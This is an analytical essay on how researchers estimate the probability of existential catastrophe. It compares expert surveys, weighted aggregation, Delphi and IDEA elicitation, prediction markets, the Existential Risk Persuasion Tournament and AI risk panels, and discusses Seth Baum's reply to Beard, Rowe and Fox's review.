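The medians of the two steps multiply to 0.15, nearly twice the median of the three experts' own conclusions, and none of the experts holds the pair of views that produces 0.15. Using means also leaves a discrepancy, because the means of the two steps multiply to 0.20 while the mean overall chance is 0.19. Researchers can avoid the discrepancy by multiplying each expert's answers first and then combining the results across experts. Risk models that pool opinions separately at every step lose the information about which answers each expert gave together.

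### Giving some people more weight

A simple average gives every expert equal weight, even if some judge better than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts before combining their answers. The experts first estimate quantities whose true values the organiser knows or can soon find out, typically giving a range for each. Experts are well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten, and they score higher if their ranges are narrow, because narrow ranges are more informative. The organiser then weights their answers to the real question by these scores. Several studies have found that this method predicts better than simple averaging, although not all statisticians accept the evidence.

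Suitable test questions for weighting experts are hard to find for existential risk. An organiser could test AI researchers on next year's benchmark scores, but nobody knows whether people who predict those well are also good at judging the chance of extinction by 2100. Weights could instead come from experts' ratings of one another, but these often mean little. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked ice-sheet experts the same question twice, two years apart, to see whose answers stayed stable, but an expert's answer can change because they were guessing or because they learned something.

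The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked more than 2,000 volunteers to forecast world events and measured their accuracy with Brier scores. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and one of 30% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, so Beard and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the project gave most weight to the highest scores. The best volunteers, whom the project called superforecasters, outperformed subject experts and professional intelligence analysts. Even an hour of training in probability improved other people's forecasts. But the superforecasters' advantage shrank considerably on questions about events more than a year away.

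Such testing is even harder for rare events. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.0001. Even after hundreds of such questions, their scores would barely differ, although one person's estimates are ten times the other's.

### Delphi, IDEA and interviews

Structured elicitation is meant to improve the judgements themselves. In the Delphi technique, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s, panel members answer the same questions separately and give their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary and asks anyone with an extreme answer to justify it. The panel then answers again, for two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for members to disagree with a senior colleague or change their minds.

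The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps the private estimates but lets experts argue directly with one another. As Murray and colleagues apply it to AI risk, each expert studies the model and background material, then makes a first estimate with written reasons. The organisers pick out the largest disagreements for a group discussion. Each expert then makes a second estimate alone, and the organisers combine the second estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) says the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and that the experts need not agree.

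For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. People tend to be less overconfident when they choose that level themselves. The method takes a lot of work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms has ten inputs, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, so a full set requires 50 best guesses, each with bounds and reasons. The researchers reduced the number of estimates by leaving out inputs that were already at least 85% likely without AI.

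David Manheim's unpublished interviews show how much an interviewer can affect experts' estimates. Manheim asked infectious disease experts about the probability of a natural disease killing a billion people. Many were unused to thinking in probabilities and denied that this could happen. He pointed out that other natural events can cause catastrophes, asked what fundamental reason ruled out such a disease, and had the experts describe the properties it would need. Nearly all then gave usable estimates that agreed reasonably well. One still thought the event impossible, but now gave the reason that public health services would always stop the disease in time. The experts refused to let Manheim quote them because they feared for their reputations.

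Zero was not a defensible answer, so the questioning probably helped. But it pushed everyone in the same direction, so their later agreement is weaker evidence. A fair test would ask equally hard questions of people who began with high estimates.

The Delphi method can produce false consensus. Members may move towards the group to avoid causing trouble or doing extra work to justify an outlying answer. Those who refuse to move then pull the result towards themselves, whether or not they know more. In direct discussion, by contrast, groups debating a divisive subject sometimes end up at more extreme positions. The spread of the final answers therefore matters as much as their average. Rowe and Beard cite a Delphi study of hepatitis C in Egypt that did not reach agreement. Its organisers considered it a failure, but a lack of agreement would be a useful finding in a field prone to overconfidence.

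### Prediction markets

A prediction market trades contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests traders collectively think the event is about 30% likely, and anyone who thinks it is more likely has a reason to buy.

This reasoning fails for extinction because the winners could never collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone certain that it will, so its price would stay near zero whatever traders believed. Distant dates also lower prices. At 3% interest, a guaranteed $1 in 75 years is worth 11 cents today, so a contract on survival would sell cheaply even if nobody feared extinction. Beard and colleagues suggest that a philanthropist could protect traders' returns. They also cite Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, who found market prices fairly well calibrated for events in the near future but significantly biased for distant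 ones.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, proposed prediction markets on near misses rather than on the catastrophes themselves. Examples include a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit or a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon. Traders would survive these events and could collect their winnings. Someone would still have to work out what the near miss implies about the probability of the full catastrophe, which is much easier for asteroids than for terrorism.

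The review's only example of a market on extinction is Metaculus, where users enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Beard and colleagues write of trades and a "market clearing price", but Metaculus is not a market because users do not buy or sell anything. The site pools the forecasts and, as Rowe and Beard describe it, gives more weight to users with better records. This is a form of weighted aggregation, a method for which the review's table lists no use on existential hazards. In February 2018, the median forecast from 96 participants was a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. Points do not remove the incentive problem either, because nobody would be alive to receive them if a forecast of extinction proved correct.

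### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Beard and colleagues singled out AI as a subject that needed more structured elicitation. The largest early attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that Tetlock co-founded. In the tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so they paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

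The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the medians were about 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

Four months of debate hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

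However, the tournament was a weak test of whether debate can change minds. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants later described hasty notes from teammates and waits of more than a week for replies. The choice of experts may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meeting, and many members of that movement regard AI as a leading threat.

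The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of who answers it. In a related survey, the tournament's organisers found that members of the public put the chance of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by wording, but the organisers did not test this in the tournament.

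By September 2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), they report that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

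This favours the experts on the speed of AI progress, but it does not settle the disagreement about extinction. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Weighting forecasts by each person's past accuracy would therefore have done little to decide between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%. The median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not reliably beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

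### Recent panels and the cost of experts

Since then the Institute has started a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median alone shows. In 2026 the panel also considered the probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

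A Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to what the review called for. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, it surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The study covered 24 AI risks, and for each one within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Assuming governments and companies add no new precautions, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

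In this study, a catastrophe means at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, so the figures cannot be compared directly. It would also be wrong to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent. If each had a 10% probability, that would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues point out that one event could count under several headings and that they did not ask for a joint probability. They add that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that the experts still disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes after three rounds. The study is useful for comparing AI risks with one another, but it does not estimate the probability of extinction.

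Suitable experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as the panel and checks their estimates against cybersecurity benchmarks and earlier human expert panels.

Using AI forecasters could make structured elicitation much cheaper. But Jackson and colleagues note that benchmarks comparing human and AI forecasters have not yet covered the technical questions most relevant to AI risk. Language models have also learned from much of the same literature as the human experts, including the old surveys. Ten copies of one model are far less independent than ten people, and averaging the copies' answers will not remove a mistake they share.

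## Whether the ratings hold up, and Seth Baum's reply

### What the review recommends

Since no method is best overall, Beard and colleagues advise researchers to choose one that suits their purpose and resources. Researchers now mostly choose according to the threat, using astronomical models for asteroids and surveys for AI. Beard and colleagues think most methods would work for more threats than they are currently used for. They suggest that a team instead consider what resources it has, whether it is writing for scientists or policymakers, and what readers will do with the estimate.

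Beard, Rowe and Fox's most specific recommendation is to use structured elicitation more. They suggest it for any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's report, which had no transparent method for arriving at its probabilities, and for AI risk, where simple surveys were the norm.

Beard, Rowe and Fox also complain that researchers keep repeating weak and even discredited estimates when better ones exist. They give examples, such as Decker's figure for supervolcanoes, but do not count how often this happens. They blame concern for reputation, because an author who admits uncertainty looks less credible, and one who sets out the reasoning gives others a chance to find mistakes.

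They point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an example of better practice, since it reports the probability of a finding separately from its authors' confidence in it. Rowe and Beard quote its statement that 1983–2012 was "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years, with "medium confidence". The confidence level reflects how much evidence there is and how far experts agree about it. A similar label would help a reader tell a 1 in 1,000 estimate based on decades of telescope observations from one based on a conference questionnaire.

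The IPCC's confidence levels would suit existential risk better than its terms for probability. The lowest probability category, "exceptionally unlikely", runs from 0 to 1%, so it would cover both a 1 in 200 risk and a 1 in a billion risk. The confidence levels treat agreement among experts as a reason for confidence. Rowe and Beard hope this would encourage experts to seek agreement, but Delphi panels sometimes agree only because members want to avoid trouble.

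The emphasis on purpose also helps explain why Beard and colleagues reject Tonn and Stiefel's plan to show the results of every method to one panel. Rowe and Beard feared that the panel would apply results outside the settings where they made sense. A count of past events is very useful for many natural hazards and may be worse than useless for a new technology, but the panel would see a percentage in both cases. This is a good objection to letting the panel's figure replace the separate results. It is weaker if the organisers publish everything, because the panel would then be doing roughly what experts do in structured elicitation, studying the evidence before giving a number.

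### Checking the ratings against the text

Beard and colleagues write that toy models and opinion surveys perform best among the more accessible methods. Their table does not support this for surveys. Fault trees match surveys on rigour, uncertainty and accessibility, and rate higher on utility (Medium against Low). Prediction markets match surveys on all four criteria.

One possible explanation is that "Medium" does not always mean the same thing. Beard and colleagues say fault trees do not perform well on accessibility, because building one takes modelling skill and detailed knowledge of the system. They give surveys the same Medium rating but count them among the accessible methods.

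Some methods can also be ranked without deciding how much each criterion matters. A method that rates at least as well as another on every criterion, and better on at least one, ranks higher however a reader weights them. Bayesian networks rank above structured elicitation in this way, with equal ratings for rigour, accessibility and utility and a better rating for uncertainty. Fault trees rank above surveys and prediction markets, and surveys rank above weighted aggregation. So every method that pools several people's opinions ranks below another method in the table, including the one that Beard and colleagues most want researchers to use.

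Their recommendation of structured elicitation may still be right. A Bayesian network needs probabilities as inputs, and for AI many of these would have to come from experts, so a team might well need both methods. Opinion was already the main source of AI estimates, and collecting it more carefully is an obvious improvement. But these reasons are not in the table, and a reader who relied on the ratings alone would choose a different method.

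The table rates weighted aggregation below simple surveys for rigour, even though Cooke's method has a good record in other fields. This rating makes sense only as a judgement about existential risk, where nobody can test whether the weights are right.

### How the ratings changed after 2018

The 2018 working paper rated eight methods as Low, Medium or High. Six of them have a close counterpart in the full review. The table below shows the 2018 rating first and leaves out the asterisks.

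| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (with toy modelling in 2020) | High → Low | Low → Low | High → High | Medium → Low |
| Individual opinion | Low → Low / Medium | High → Very Low | High → High | High → Low |
| Simple aggregation | Medium → Medium | Low → Low | High → Medium | High → Low |
| Cooke's method (weighted aggregation in 2020) | High → Low / Medium | High → Low | Medium → Low | Medium → Low |
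| Delphi (enhanced solicitation in 2020) | High → High / Medium | High → Medium | Low → Low | High → Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium → Medium | Medium → Low | Medium → Medium | Medium → Low |

Of these 24 ratings, 15 fell, one rose and eight stayed the same. Some of the change comes from revisions to the categories. The full review combined toy models with extrapolation, divided a single "modelling" category into three and dropped the separate row for superforecasting. It also added a "Very Low" rating and the split ratings.

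The criteria also changed. In 2018, the uncertainty rating partly reflected whether a method could produce a useful result when little is known. A person can always offer an opinion, which may be why individual opinion scored High. In the full review, it reflects whether a method helps to quantify doubt and overcome bias, so Very Low is a reasonable rating for individual opinion. Rigour in 2018 mainly meant that an estimate was not arbitrary. Counting past eruptions does well by that standard, but less well when judged by how much of the available evidence it can use.

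The fall in the ratings for Cooke's method is harder to attribute to wording. Rowe and Beard had already written in 2018 that it was not well suited to existential risk, but they rated it High for both rigour and uncertainty. They may have been rating how well it works in other fields.

These changes show how much the ratings depend on the definitions. Extrapolation ranked above surveys for rigour in 2018 and below them in 2020. This does not mean the evaluators were inconsistent, because they were answering different questions each time. A proper test of the ratings would give several independent people the same definitions and report how often they agreed. The accessibility ratings look the most dependable, since none moved by more than one step.

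### Baum on severity

Seth Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, and co-wrote the fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war. His reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, appeared in *Futures* in 2020. Baum calls the review excellent, and most of his reply extends it.

The review leaves severity aside, but the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on it. Baum writes that probability as

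P(existential catastrophe) = P1 × P2.

P1 is the chance of the initial event, such as a nuclear war. P2 is the chance that the event, if it happens, does at least as much harm as the collapse of civilisation. To calculate P2, an analyst estimates a probability distribution for the severity S of the event and takes the share of it at or above a threshold T:

P2 = P(S ≥ T).

Researchers can often estimate P1 with ordinary risk analysis, but P2 depends on how well the survivors cope, so the two factors require different kinds of research.

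Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for laboratory research shows how much P2 can matter. They put the chance that such research causes a pandemic at 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, which gives a risk of 0.0000016% to 0.00008% a year. The first factor comes from a calculation that others can check and dispute, but the second is a guess, and a guess of 1 in 100 would make the risk a hundred times higher.

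Even for asteroids, P2 is poorly known. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), cites a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid more than a kilometre across will hit the Earth in the coming century. Astronomers can estimate this because they have tracked about 95% of such objects. But scholars disagree about whether an impact like that of the ten-kilometre asteroid 66 million years ago would kill everyone. Similarly, one team estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, largely through famine, while another expects much less soot in the atmosphere and milder effects. The review's High ratings for adapted models are therefore easier to accept for the chance of an impact than for the chance that an impact ends civilisation.

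Michael Aird, who compiled the *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), adds that the threshold is uncertain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nuclear war has a 10% chance of killing at least 90% of humanity and a 1% chance of killing at least 99%. P2 is then 10% if civilisation collapses for good once 90% of people are dead, and 1% if it takes 99%. Someone who thinks the two thresholds equally likely should use the average, 5.5%. Better models of the war would not show which threshold is right.

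Baum also discusses catastrophes that overlap. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world recovering from nuclear war, which might be unable to organise a mission to deflect an asteroid. The chance of disaster from the asteroid then depends on whether the war has happened, and estimating the two threats separately will leave this out.

In their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox raise concerns about terms such as "existential catastrophe", which can be used either to describe an event or to judge it. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". Cremer and Kemp point out in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that, on Bostrom's account, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would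 count as an existential catastrophe, though many people would call it a success. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the possible definitions and finds that the meaning of the term is still not completely clear.

This concern doesn't undermine Baum's formula, which works for any threshold that an author states clearly. But two people who agree about every physical and social effect of a war could still disagree about P2, because they count different futures as catastrophes. Human extinction is a more factual threshold, so estimates that use it are easier to compare.

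### Effort and quality

Baum revisits the ten methods and finds that the easier ones generally produce worse results. The review's own ratings fit this pattern with one exception. The three methods with High accessibility have rigour ratings from Very Low to Low / Medium. All three with Medium accessibility have Medium rigour, and the only method with Very Low accessibility has High rigour. The exception is weighted aggregation, which is hard to apply and still does poorly. The pattern is not independent evidence, however, because the same people rated both qualities and may have expected a trade-off between them.

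Beard and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off but argue that the field could easily improve on both counts. The two positions are compatible because Baum is comparing different methods, and a researcher can also apply the same method more carefully.

For example, suppose a toy model multiplies two independent inputs, each with a 90% range of 10% to 50%. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of 1% to 25%. This overstates the uncertainty, because both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the correct 90% range for the product is about 1.6% to 16%. A simple simulation on a laptop will find this range with far less work than building a Bayesian network.

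Easy improvements have limits. A better way of combining ranges will not help if the inputs are guesses, like the 1 in 10,000 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used in their multiplication.

### When a decision needs a probability

Baum argues that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability of a catastrophe, and that analysts should start from a real decision. Suppose a better warning system would be worth its cost if the chance of inadvertent nuclear war were above 0.0005% a year. The range that Rowe and Beard give for Barrett and colleagues' model, 0.001% to 7%, lies entirely above that level, so a government that trusts the range can go ahead without a more precise estimate. If the system were more expensive and worth buying only above 1% a year, which is inside the range, the government would have reason to pay for more research.

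In *Risk & Decision Analysis*, GCRI describes its policy as a middle course between quantifying everything and refusing to quantify anything very uncertain. It quantifies a risk only when there is "a sufficiently rigorous basis for doing so".

Beard, Rowe and Fox reply that the context of an estimate affects which kinds of claim are appropriate. The working paper had already separated estimates meant for accurate prediction from those meant for setting priorities or coordinating different groups. Rowe and Beard class Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1 in 10,000 as the last of these. Millett and Snyder-Beattie were arguing that research on preventing pandemics is neglected, so they deliberately chose a low figure. If the research is worth funding at that level of risk, readers who think the risk is higher should also agree to fund it.

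The same figure is misleading in a ranking of threats, because it is a cautious minimum. Anyone who compares it with a survey's best guess for AI, which is a central estimate, will tend to underrate biological risk. Rowe and Beard therefore want authors to state what each estimate is for. This would help, but that purpose can get lost when someone copies the number into a table. Stating it also does not make a figure chosen for its persuasive effect more accurate.

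### The objection to treating threats separately

Cremer and Kemp object to estimating risk one threat at a time. They call such models simplistic and say the models have moved the field away from best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. In Baum's terms, fragile food supplies or weak governments could raise P2 for many threats at once, and looking at P1 for each threat would not reveal this. Beard and colleagues noted the same limitation in most of the studies they reviewed. The objection is a reason to study shared weaknesses as well as hazards, but it does not give policymakers another way to compare threats such as asteroids and pandemics.

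### Whether practice has changed

Aird published the database in April 2020, a few months after the review appeared online. In keeping with Baum's formula, it lists estimates of existential catastrophe separately from estimates of lesser disasters, and overall probabilities separately from those that assume some event has already happened. It also records which estimates appear in the review's appendix and whether Aird had properly read the original source. Aird warns that the estimates are probably far from independent, because many of the people who made them had seen each other's figures.

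The AI entries show why this context matters. They range from 0.05% to 50%, although the lowest figure, by James Fodor, covers only one route to catastrophe. The database lists an estimate of about 10% by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano alongside his comment, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

People who reuse the estimates are not always so careful. An edited copy of Aird's spreadsheet converts eight estimates of total risk to a one-century period and averages them, giving 18.2%. The eight include Rees's figure, which is about the survival of civilisation, and two that come from variants of the doomsday argument. Without Rees's figure alone, the average would be 13.5%. The copy omits Stern's 10%, on the grounds that Stern never meant it as an estimate. But it gives the upper end of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range as 0.008% a year, a hundred times the product of their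 two inputs. The mistake may have come from an earlier list, since, according to the entry, the compiler had not properly read the paper.

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the review when discussing why extinction is so hard to quantify, and the methods behind the figures in his article follow the pattern it described. The figures for natural threats come from geological records, astronomical surveys and the long survival of the genus *Homo*, which suggests a risk of less than 1 in 870,000 a year. He gives no probability of extinction for nuclear war or climate change. The figures for AI and engineered pandemics are opinions. He reports Toby Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over the next century, and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally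 bad.

ÓhÉigeartaigh says that these figures are subjective and contain some guesswork, but he notes that Ord's total of about 1 in 6 is similar to the 19% from the 2008 Oxford survey. That agreement is weak support, because Ord worked at the same institute as the survey's organisers. The article does not use the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, although the tournament's organisers had published them in 2023. Researchers have begun the structured elicitation that Beard, Rowe and Fox asked for, but the informal 2008 survey still appears beside the newer estimates.
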